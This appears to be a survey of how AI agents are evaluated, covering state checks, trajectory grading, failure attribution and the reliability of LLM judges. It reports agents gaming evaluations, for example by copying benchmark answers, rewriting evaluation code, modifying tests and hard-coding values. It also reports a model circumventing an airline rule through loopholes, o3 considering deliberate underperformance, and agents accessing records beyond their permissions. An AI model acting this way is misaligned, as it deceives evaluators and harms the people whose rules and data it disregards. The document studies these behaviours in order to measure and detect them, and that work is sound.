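In one task, the agent must clean sales data. Suppose it passes three modules but fails the reporting module, which has a weight of 0.21. If the gate passes, Q = 1 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.79. If the agent also overwrote a protected file, the gate fails and Q = 0 × 0.79 = 0.

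FrontierCode's formula has the same form, but its multiplier depends mainly on hidden tests of correctness, whereas in Harness-Bench an ordinary error lowers only the score of the module it affects. Multiplying by the gate stops an agent from making up for a breach with good work elsewhere. If safety were just another module with a weight of 0.10, an agent that leaked customer data and did everything else correctly would score 0.90. With the gate, however, a zero is hard to interpret, because the agent may have achieved nothing, or it may have finished the job and altered one protected file. An evaluator has to report gate failures separately to distinguish these cases.

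In 195 of the tasks, a "mutation contract" lists the existing resources the agent may change. This is the predicate's allowed list in written form. It suits office work, where the agent has to edit some existing files and leave the rest alone.

These checks can catch mistakes that the agent's own verification misses. In one task, six people must each submit two documents, and the agent must archive the latest valid versions, fill in a register and remind only those with something missing. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Luna overlooked a declaration that was still valid, recorded it as missing and sent its owner an unnecessary reminder. The archive, register and reminder agreed with one another, and the agent's verification of the files succeeded. The grader compared the results with the correct ones and scored the trial 0. In a different harness, the same model kept the declaration and scored 1.

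Overall results also depend on whether partial credit counts. On the 274 tasks that involve no images or other media, Yao, Tan and colleagues report that 50.8% of trials scored at least 0.80 but only 26.2% earned full credit. A team that wants unattended automation might care about the full-credit rate, while the share scoring at least 0.80 might be more useful to a team that can finish the last fifth of the work by hand.

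### When there is no database to inspect

All of these designs need a working backend. A company that wants to test an agent on dozens of internal services may not have a safe copy of them, and building one can take as long as building AppWorld did. Chuang and colleagues, at PayPal, replace the backend with language models and grade a "proxy state", a model's reconstruction of what the database would contain.

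The evaluator first writes a scenario with the user's goal, the facts about the account, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. The trial then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent calls a tool, for example to add $200 to a balance.
2. A language model plays the tool. It reads the current proxy state and returns a plausible response.
3. Another model, the state tracker, reads the whole trajectory so far and writes out the new proxy state. It records a change only if the tool's response indicated success.
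4. At the end, an LLM judge compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

The tracker rereads the full history at every step so that one mistake doesn't carry into every later state. Three people checked 50 of its updates and found 92% correct. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 81% to 97%.

Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between people and the LLM judges, but agreement was lower on whether the agent achieved the goal, the label that determines the score. Two experts and the judge all agreed on that label in 82.7% of 50 conversations. They all agreed 94.7% of the time on each of two other labels, which record whether the simulated tools and users invented information. The three figures average 90.7%.

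Scores also depend on which models play the supporting roles. The table gives the percentage of goals completed in three setups.

| Agent | OpenAI model in all supporting roles | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge only | Gemini 2.5 Pro in all supporting roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
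| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The agents rank in the same order in every column, but their individual scores vary by up to 12 points. Proxy state is therefore better for ranking agents than for estimating how often an agent will succeed.

It also isn't independent of the trajectory, which is the main advantage of a real state check. In the refund trial, the tool returned a timeout although the payment had gone through. A state tracker that relied on the timeout would record no refund, and after the second call it would record one. The double payment could not occur in such an environment, so nobody could test how the agent handles it.

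### Who decides what the goal is

A real database reliably shows what the agent did, but judging whether that was right depends on a goal state that a person wrote and may have gotten wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require cancellations that the policy forbids. Princeton HAL now offers the other 26 tasks as a separate test.

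Yano and colleagues found that, after several rounds of correction, about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid in October 2026. In some, the agent had to guess the right payment card. On six airline tasks that they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate rose from 27.8% in the English original to 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version. Translation is unlikely to explain the gain, since the same model scored about ten points lower in Japanese on the unmodified airline tasks. Weaker models gained little or did worse on the repaired tasks, so faulty goals mainly lower the scores of the strongest agents.

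*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reported a more favourable result, in which three LLM judges gave τ³-Bench's airline tasks perfect marks. The judges compared written descriptions of the expected behaviour with the task and the policy. Yano and colleagues inspected the tasks by hand and ran them, which is more likely to expose a goal that a correct agent can't reach.

They also found a fault in how τ-bench averages its results. The software treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors and, if retries didn't help, dropped the trial from the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this rule and 28.7% when such trials counted as failures.

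Better review can catch many of these errors. Two people who had not written the banking tasks checked each expected database and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. Shi, Zytek and colleagues went through all the trajectories again after the experiments to look for loopholes.

Review cannot settle every case, as Claude Opus 4.5's "failed" flight tasks in τ²-bench show. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the benchmark expected the agent to refuse them. Anthropic found that the model had discovered two ways around the rule:

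- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, on the reasoning that this was not a modification.
- It upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for that cabin. Sometimes it moved the passenger back down afterwards.

The model's recorded reasoning included sympathy for customers in difficult situations, such as one who had to travel after a death in the family. The trials failed because the final database contained a new flight instead of the old one in the goal state.

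The customer may have been better off, but the airline wrote the rule to prevent exactly this outcome, and Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that the model followed the letter of the policy and not its spirit. In the example trajectory in the original τ-bench paper, a customer also wants to change a basic economy flight, and the agent correctly offers to cancel and rebook, because the booking is less than 24 hours old and the policy permits cancellation. Whether cancelling and rebooking is correct or a violation therefore depends on what the policy's author intended.

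An evaluator could accept several goal states instead of one, but would still have to decide whether to include the rebooked flight. Clearer instructions worked better in this case. The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route. Anthropic advises against using τ²-bench's airline section to compare models. It had an interest in that conclusion because the loopholes lowered its own model's score, but the faults that Princeton HAL and Yano and colleagues found in the airline tasks also support it.

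### Harm that leaves the state unchanged

Even with a perfect goal state, checking the final database misses violations that leave it as expected. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a τ-bench task after issuing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. An agent could also read records it had no reason to open, tell one customer another's address, or delete a file and restore it before the trial ends.

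As with the refund agent's skipped identity check, a state grader can detect such violations only if the environment records them. In Harness-Bench's paperwork task, the local messaging service records every reminder, so the grader can detect one that the agent should not have sent. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the graders in ToolSandbox, a benchmark with 1,032 scenarios, check the final state as well as intermediate milestones and events that must never happen during the trial.

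## Grading the path the agent took

Evaluators who read trajectories can look for violations that the result may not show, such as the refund agent's skipped identity check. They can often also learn why a trial passed or failed.

### The case for log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation requires log analysis, by which they mean systematically tracking and analysing an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. People who rely on a benchmark score usually infer that it reflects a real capability, that the capability will carry over to everyday use, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong without affecting the score.

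Agents can inflate their scores by taking shortcuts. Some web agents that were supposed to research factual questions found the benchmark's dataset in a public repository and copied the answers. Other agents rewrote the evaluation code to report success. Faults in the test can lower a score. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% only by installing missing Python packages.

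Even an accurate score may poorly predict how an agent performs in real use. If most failures come from a time limit, a slightly faster agent can gain many points without being any better at the work. Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs can stop an otherwise capable web agent.

The score can also hide danger. A coding agent that fails because of a syntax error and one that fails by deleting a Git branch (a line of development in a project's version history) both score zero. In its recorded reasoning during one capability test, OpenAI's model o3 considered underperforming on purpose, but it then answered honestly, so its output was the same as that of a model that had never considered it.

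To show how log analysis works, Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. LLM judges then read the failed trials alongside the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found 25 faulty tasks: nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

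Those averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Removing tasks that almost every agent fails would raise the average even if the tasks were sound, so the correction is only as reliable as the manual check. Of the 24 tasks the SABER team flagged in an earlier review, 20 were also flagged in the manual check, which gives it some independent support.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

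Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary.** They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.
- **Only results matter in the real world.** They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict later behaviour, and a success that depends on a shortcut may not survive a small change in the environment. This is a good reason to read the log, but not to deduct points for an unusual route, so it is compatible with Anthropic's advice to grade what the agent produced.
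- **LLM judges bring back the same problems at a higher level.** They reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that a few readings cost less than more trials.

Reading trajectories by hand is slow by comparison. For the audit of tool-calling tests in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts spent 89 hours on 496 trajectories, about 11 minutes each.

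### Scoring, diagnosing and checking the test

Evaluators read logs for three purposes that are easy to confuse. In the refund trial, an evaluator scoring the agent would find that it broke a rule by paying without checking identity. A developer diagnosing the failure would find that the agent paid twice because it treated a timeout as proof that no money had moved, and might make the harness look up the payment before any retry. A benchmark maintainer checking whether the test was fair should repair the task if the agent had no tool for looking up payments.

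*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether an agent can solve a coding challenge and whether the evaluation worked as intended. The US standards agency NIST promotes AI-assisted transcript review to check the evaluation. In one trial from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The benchmark marked the trial as a pass because the database was unchanged and the rubric did not require the return. The log shows that the agent did nothing useful and that the grader is faulty.

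The evaluator's purpose determines which errors are tolerable. Kirgis and colleagues advise minimising missed cases when searching for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, because people can easily check a few false alarms. An evaluator who wants to know how much a behaviour affects success has to limit both kinds of error. They also need to check which trials the behaviour occurs in, because a shortcut that agents attempt only in trials they fail has not inflated the score.

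### Matching tool calls

The cheapest way to grade a path is to write down the expected tool calls and have a program compare them with the actual ones. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, defines three modes:

```
exact       the actual calls are the expected calls, in the same order
in order    the expected calls all occur in that order; extra calls may come between
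any order   the expected calls all occur; order and extra calls do not matter
```

Suppose two agents attempt the refund task, which has the reference below. In both trials, the refund tool reports a timeout even though the payment has gone through.

```
reference    verify_identity, get_order, refund, close_ticket
careful      get_order, verify_identity, refund (timeout), list_payments, close_ticket
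paid twice   verify_identity, get_order, refund (timeout), refund, close_ticket
```

The careful agent looks up the order first, which the policy allows as long as the identity check comes before the payment. After the timeout, it lists the payments, sees that the $80 was sent, and closes the ticket. Its trajectory is valid, but whoever wrote the reference trajectory did not expect it.

| Mode | Careful agent | Agent that paid twice |
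|---|---|---|
| Exact | Fail | Fail |
| In order | Fail | Pass |
| Any order | Pass | Pass |

Exact and in-order matching both wrongly fail the careful agent. In-order matching also passes the agent that paid twice, because it allows extra calls, and the second refund counts as one. Any-order matching passes both agents.

Partial credit does not solve the problem. The evaluation library from Pydantic, which makes tools for Python developers, grades in-order matches with an F1 score:

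F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

p is the share of actual calls that match the reference, and r is the share of expected calls that the agent made, counting only calls in the right order. If the evaluator includes failed calls, the careful agent has p = 3/5 and r = 3/4, for a score of 0.67. The agent that paid twice has p = 4/5 and r = 1, for a score of 0.89. By default, the library ignores calls that ended in an error, which removes the timed-out refund from both records. The careful agent's score then drops to 0.50, and the agent that paid twice gets a perfect 1.00.

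The "unordered" mode in LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* is stricter than ADK's any-order mode, despite the similar name. It requires the same calls as the reference, so the careful agent would fail because of its extra lookup. LangChain's "superset" mode allows extra calls, as ADK's any-order mode does, and its "subset" mode forbids calls outside the reference.

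Matching works best when the procedure is fixed, or when a developer wants to know whether an update has changed the steps the agent usually takes. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) uses all three kinds of matching for map analysis, and its in-order measure allows extra data checks. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes software that accepts several valid routes and scores the agent against one of them. The paper also warns that a list of calls does not show whether the agent used the results. For example, an agent could call the identity tool, receive a mismatch and still make the payment.

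### Milestones and forbidden actions

An evaluator can instead specify a few events that must happen and a few that must not. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, give the example of a user who asks a phone assistant to send a message while mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The phone's settings show mobile service as on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
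3. It calls the message tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent in this example first tries to send the message, gets a connection error, switches on mobile service and tries again. The failed attempt costs it nothing, because the grader looks for the assignment of steps to milestones that fits best and respects the required order. Each milestone gets a similarity between 0 and 1, and the score is

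score = average milestone similarity × (1 if no forbidden event occurred, otherwise 0)

With three perfect milestones and a similarity of 0.8 for the message text, the agent scores 0.95. Lu and colleagues call the forbidden events "minefields" and use them mainly for impossible tasks. For example, an agent that can't find out the current time should never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times, because it would have to make up one of the times.

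Two rules would be enough to separate the trials of the refund task: no refund before a successful identity check, and no second refund of the same order. The careful agent follows both, and the agent that refunded the order twice breaks the second.

Milestones can still be too specific. *DynaRev* (2026), which uses milestones to decide when a simulated user changes the goal, recommends that each milestone describe a stage of the task rather than a particular path through a website. For example, reaching the search stage should count even if the search finds nothing.

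Checks for forbidden actions need the trajectory, since, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out, a check on the final position cannot require that an action never occurred. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, therefore count a violation even if the agent later repairs it. A travel agent that at any point holds two tickets for the same leg has broken the rule, even if it cancels one. They report three marks, each 0 or 1, and their product:

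J = G × P × E

G is 1 if the agent reached the goal, P is 1 if it obeyed the rules on the way, and E is 1 if evidence supports its report. A code repair that passes every hidden test gets G = 1, but it gets E = 0 if the agent never tested the version it submitted. None of the marks depends on how closely the agent followed a reference route.

Obeying a rule against certain actions is weak evidence of competence, because an agent that does nothing also obeys it. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents passed all the forbidden-action and related checks in 91.2% of 2,640 trials on tasks that had them, but met all the requirements in only 66.8%.

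Writing the rules takes work. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts them automatically. AgentPex found procedural violations in a τ²-bench airline trial that had earned full marks.

Zhu and colleagues also tested what agents do after an unclear reply like the refund tool's timeout. In 12 tasks, an operation returned a status such as "pending". Each task had two hidden versions, one in which the operation had taken effect and one in which it had not. Fifteen open-weight models completed 70 of 180 trials (39%) under ordinary conditions, 67 of 180 (37%) when the operation had taken effect, and 14 of 180 (8%) when it had not.

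The logs help explain the gap. In 235 of the 310 trials in which the agent received the unclear reply, it did not successfully check the state or retry. Agents that assumed the operation had worked passed when it had, so testing only that version would have revealed almost no weakness. The results from both versions are enough to expose the weakness, and the trajectories show what the agents failed to do.

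### Turns, tokens and repeated calls

Process measures describe how much work a trial took. ADK reports the number of tool calls, model calls, tokens and seconds for every test, but doesn't let developers set a pass mark for them. If token use rises while the number of model calls stays the same, developers can tell that the average call has become longer. Time is less reliable because it also depends on the load on the model's server.

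*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong et al., 2026) compares two agents that solved the same SWE-bench task. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 took 10 steps and made no failed calls. OpenCode with GLM-5 took 49 steps and repeatedly had to recover from failures. Both runs count equally toward a pass rate, although the longer one may cost more and come closer to a step limit.

Shu and colleagues sort the steps in each log into nine types of action, such as reading a file, searching or running a command. Fixed rules then flag patterns such as search loops and skipped verification. Across 2,500 trajectories, they found that the flags mainly indicate which tasks are difficult, with search loops the most stable sign. Because a loop may mean that the task is hard rather than that the agent works badly, they offer the method for diagnosis and not as a replacement for the pass rate.

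Repeated calls also need careful grading. A second refund call can lose money, a second order lookup wastes a little time, and repeated requests to a server that is still starting up may be correct. *AgentCompass* found that repeated tool calls dominated Gemini 3.1 Pro's problem cases, while DeepSeek-V4-pro's mainly involved repeated text. These are shares of each model's own problem cases, so they do not show which model has more problems. GPT-5.5, for instance, had very few problem cases.

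### Judges that read a trajectory

An LLM judge can apply criteria that are hard to write as code. In one of ADK's methods, the judge reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls, and answers yes or no to each item on a rubric. For a refund, one item could be whether the agent found out what had happened to the payment before retrying. ADK repeats the judgement several times and takes the majority answer. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the judge scores the whole trajectory from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe the reference as one valid solution but not the only one.

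A judge can also assess individual steps. *HINTBench* (2026) numbers every message and asks the judge to list the steps that break a constraint, such as acting outside the user's authorisation. The judge reads the full trajectory, including how the trial ended, so it may fault a step that was reasonable at the time. Another approach shows the judge only the steps up to the one being assessed. The judge then has roughly the same information the agent had, but may overlook a harmless-looking step that causes trouble later.

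### Finding the first decisive error

When an agent fails after hundreds of steps, a developer wants to know where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *FALAT* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it would recover the outcome. Together, these definitions give

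t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t would turn failure into success

An evaluator can test a candidate step t by restoring the environment to that step, supplying a better action and letting the agent continue. The test has to be repeated several times because agents behave differently from run to run.

Most methods ask a judge instead. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists three strategies from the Who&When benchmark. In the all-at-once strategy, the judge reads the whole log and names a step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) sets out the other two:

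- **Step by step.** The judge reads step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on, until it reports an error. If the error is at the end of a 1,000-step log, the judge has to process about 500,000 steps in total, because it rereads the earlier ones each time.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again. This takes about 10 decisions for 1,000 steps, but one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half.

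*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) avoids a judge by calculating a score for every step and choosing the lowest.

In a system with several agents, researchers also measure whether the method identifies the agent that made the decisive error. If a planner made that error at step 8 and the judge picks the planner's message at step 12, the judge has identified the right agent but the wrong step.

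Sometimes no single step is decisive. The original refund trial failed because the agent paid twice and never checked identity. If both rules are compulsory, fixing only one error still leaves a failed trial. The missing check also has no definite position, since the agent could have made it at any point before the first payment. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labels for decisive steps are costly and often ambiguous. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for several acceptable steps and several responsible agents or components.

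The cause may also lie outside the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which outdated search results lead to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent follows it exactly, and a check catches the error late. It recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence doesn't show which possible cause was responsible. This verdict is less satisfying than identifying the step that failed, but it keeps a developer from repairing the wrong component.

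### Small behavioural tests

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend testing individual behaviours before a long trial goes wrong. They describe developers who run large benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, see the score move by a few points and don't know why. A behavioural test instead checks one observable action, such as whether the agent asks a question when a request is vague or runs the validator after changing a build file.

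In Mullen and Gunderman's code example, a test sends an agent a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if the agent calls the web search tool. If the test starts to fail after a change to the prompt, the developer knows which behaviour has changed. Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting with a test for one recent mistake.

They recommend strict checks only for simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tools and prefer looser checks based on results, such as an LLM judge. They also track pass rates over batches of runs, since a single run can fail by chance. They think these checks are mainly for catching regressions, and that end-to-end benchmarks are still needed to test whether the agent can do the whole job.

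The argument is based on engineering experience rather than a measured comparison, but it fits the evidence about matching. The weather test would pass an agent that searched and then ignored the results. Mullen and Gunderman also suggest letting a language model rewrite its own prompt until a failing test passes. This could easily produce an agent that makes the required call but gains nothing from it, which an end-to-end test can catch.

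### What the record leaves out

A trajectory can leave out some of what the model saw or generated. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider, so its full context can be hard to reconstruct. The provider may also withhold the model's reasoning or supply only a summary. ADK can report how many reasoning tokens a model used, but you can't tell from that number what the model was considering.

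Evaluators have to interpret even a complete list of calls. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) observes that ordinary trajectories record the tools and their parameters, but not whether an action followed the policy or whether the data supported what the agent told the user. To judge the $80 refund, an evaluator also needs the refund policy and the order record.

Written reasoning can be valuable because it may show what an agent intends before it acts. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares stated intentions with actual calls and labels cases in which the agent announced one tool and used another, changed the parameters, or never made the call. This comparison finds contradictions, but a match does not establish that the stated reason caused the action. An agent may write that it is checking identity because the policy requires it, when it would have made the same call anyway. An evaluator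 can test this by removing that requirement and running the task again.

The absence of suspicious reasoning is also weak evidence that the agent didn't rely on memory. If GPT-5.2 had relied on its memory of Django without mentioning it in its reasoning, it could have made the same calls and submitted the same patch.

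## How often result and path disagree, and how well judges read a path

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, or work properly and still fail. How much this weakens a score based on results alone depends on how often it happens and on whether evaluators can detect it. In the refund task, the four combinations could look like this:

| | Acceptable path | Unacceptable path |
|---|---|---|
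| **Right result** | The agent checks identity and refunds $80 once | The agent refunds $80 once but never checks identity |
| **Wrong result** | The agent checks identity, finds the payment service down, and tells the customer it could not pay | The agent refunds $80 twice and never checks identity |

If an agent reaches the right result by an acceptable path, that is evidence that it can do the task, and the trial gave no sign of danger. This counts in favour of deployment, but one trial isn't enough to tell how reliably the agent would do it again.

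When an agent reaches the right result by an unacceptable path, the trial is harder to interpret. If the agent copied the answer, the trial is weak evidence that it can do the task, though the copying may have harmed nobody. If the agent skipped the identity check, it may have shown all the skill the task requires, but a company could not safely let it handle refunds.

A wrong result reached by an acceptable path may reflect a lack of ability or a problem with the test. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was unsure it had enough evidence. Such an agent could still be safe and useful if a person handles the cases it leaves open. Across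 AssistantBench and two science benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

A wrong result reached by an unacceptable path can be the worst outcome for safety, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish it from a harmless failure.

Researchers call a right result that conceals a procedural violation a "corrupt success". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes it from a "false success", in which the agent claims to have finished but the result is wrong. A check of the database can expose a false success. A corrupt success passes that check, so its frequency is the main evidence on whether a right result is enough:

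corrupt share = right results by unacceptable paths / all right results

### Procedure violations in customer service

*Beyond Task Completion* reports this share for three models on τ-bench, with four trials per task. The judge, GPT-5, read each transcript alongside the policy and the answer key. A successful trial kept its pass only if the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, reported data correctly, did what it said it was doing, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

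| Model and domain | Passed τ-bench | Also met all six conditions | Corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The conditions also reversed the order of two models on retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by τ-bench's own measure but lost to it under the stricter one. Reliability fell further, because every trial of a task has to meet the conditions. GPT-5's pass^4 on retail tasks, the share of tasks it passes in all four trials, dropped from 58% to 24%.

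These shares are large partly because the definition is broad. On the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements, such as Mistral-Large-3's arithmetic errors in refund calculations and invented flight details. False statements can harm a customer, but an evaluator could catch some of them without examining the agent's tool calls, by grading its messages more thoroughly than τ-bench does. Under the six conditions, a minor misstatement is also as disqualifying as an unauthorised refund.

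Researchers manually reviewed all 131 airline trials that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They did not report how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, so it may have judged its own trials more leniently. Some violations may also come from errors in τ-bench's airline answer keys, because an agent can match a few of those keys only by breaking a rule.

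### Permission breaches

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used HarnessAudit to look for permission breaches. The framework records tool calls, access to files and records, and messages between agents. Its 210 tasks are ordinary requests in fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each includes decoys, such as a plausible record that the agent is not allowed to open. The agents cannot see the rules that the audit applies afterwards.

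The main measure is an adherence score, which starts at 1 and falls with the number and severity of violations. Among runs that completed at least 80% of the task, adherence ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 across ten combinations of model and harness. More capable systems were not safer. For example, in the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completion and 0.17 for adherence on access to files and records, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.71. Agents usually chose a sensible tool and then applied it to a record outside their authority.

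A few trials with many violations can produce the same average adherence score as many trials with one each, so a score of 0.40 does not mean that 60% of right answers involved a breach. The tasks also typically involved several agents with separate permissions. Adherence was 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for files and records with a single agent, but 0.64 and 0.63 with several. The results are good evidence that completing a task and respecting permissions are different abilities, but a company can't use them to predict how often its own agent will exceed its permissions.

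### Looked-up answers and hard-coded values

Some of the clearest examples of shortcuts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes an automated analysis of 2,184 HAL trajectories. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across the benchmark's dataset in a web search, opened the page and found the answer. In another, DeepSeek V3 was supposed to reproduce a paper's results but submitted a hard-coded value after failing to render the necessary file.

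Kapoor and colleagues report detailed results for 1,634 of the transcripts. They used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for specified behaviours, and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. On AssistantBench, they counted eight cases in which agents found the reference answer online. On the two science benchmarks, they saw several agents hard-code plausible values to pass tests. These cases show that agents take such shortcuts, but neither source estimates how often.

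*AgentCompass* reports how often correct coding solutions involve behaviour such as modifying tests or retrieving the reference patch. Its analyser examined the correct solutions of seven models on two variants of SWE-bench and flagged those that showed such behaviour. The last column of the table shows what each model's SWE-bench Pro score would be if none of the flagged solutions counted.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro score | Flagged share, Pro | Flagged share, Multilingual | Pro score without flagged solutions |
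|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 78.8% | 39.1% | 9.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 9.7% | 5.6% | 59.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 58.1% | 17.2% | 20.5% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 50.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.6% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.3% | 19.0% | 22.0% | 31.8% |

GLM-5.2 drops from first place to fourth. The last column probably overcorrects, because *AgentCompass* defines a suspected shortcut by what the agent did, whether or not it affected the outcome. An agent that looked for the reference patch, failed to find it and then fixed the bug itself would still lose the point. The correct reduction for each model therefore lies between zero and the full amount, and the ranking of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 depends on the size of those reductions.

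A model's shortcut rate also varies by benchmark, so a rate measured on one can't be assumed to hold on another. GLM-5.2's flagged share is four times as high on Pro as on Multilingual, while Qwen3.5's is four times as high on Multilingual as on Pro.

### Agreement between judges and people

Most of these rates depend on an LLM judge, and recent comparisons often find that such judges agree well with people. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compared its judge with human annotators on 100 trajectories. The judge and the annotators agreed on 97.0% of task verdicts (κ = 0.94) and 95.7% of individual criteria (κ = 0.89). Each trajectory had only one annotator, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

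People often disagree about trajectories too. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 trajectories as successes or failures. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion, which is a κ of about 0.77 because successes and failures were almost evenly balanced. The κ of 0.94 between judge and human on *iPrefBench* probably means that its criteria are unusually clear, since better judgement alone can't remove disagreement over vague criteria.

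How a judge reads the trajectory affects its accuracy. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared two judges with human annotators on 128 phone-agent trajectories produced by Claude Opus 4.6. One judge read the whole trajectory, and the other assessed the steps separately and in parallel. The second judge was too lenient, with an average rubric score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from the annotators. It credited 188 criteria that the annotators had rejected, while the whole-trajectory judge credited 79. The whole-trajectory judge also rejected 69 criteria that the annotators had accepted, so its errors were split almost evenly between too lenient and too strict.

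The choice of judge model also matters. Most pairs of judge models in *iOSWorld* had agreement scores between 0.74 and 0.90, but GPT-5.4's scores with the others were only 0.53 to 0.74. AgentRewardBench (2025), an earlier test of judges on web-agent trajectories, found that no judge was best everywhere.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when violations are rare. If 5% of trials contain one, a judge that never flags a violation still agrees with a perfect expert on 95% of trials. Evaluators therefore need at least the judge's recall, which is the share of violating trials it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean trials it flags. Precision, the share of flagged trials that contain a violation, depends on both rates and on how common violations are. Jain and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges of single responses had true-negative rates below 25%, meaning that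 they rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong responses.

### Tests with planted faults

One way to measure recall without human labels is to plant known faults in correct trajectories. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk where a scripted agent follows the procedure correctly. The software then changes one step, replays the calls and records the result. The test set has 100 clean trajectories and 300 with one fault each, such as a missing eligibility check, a wrong refund amount or an invented promise to the customer.

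| Judge | Faulty trials flagged | Clean trials flagged | Faults flagged with the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, request and final reply only | 61% | 33% | Not applicable |
| 14B model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 72% |
| 14B model, majority of three readings | 84% | 1% | 75% |
| 8B model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | 74% |
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 67% |

(14B and 8B mean 14 and 8 billion parameters, which makes both models small.)

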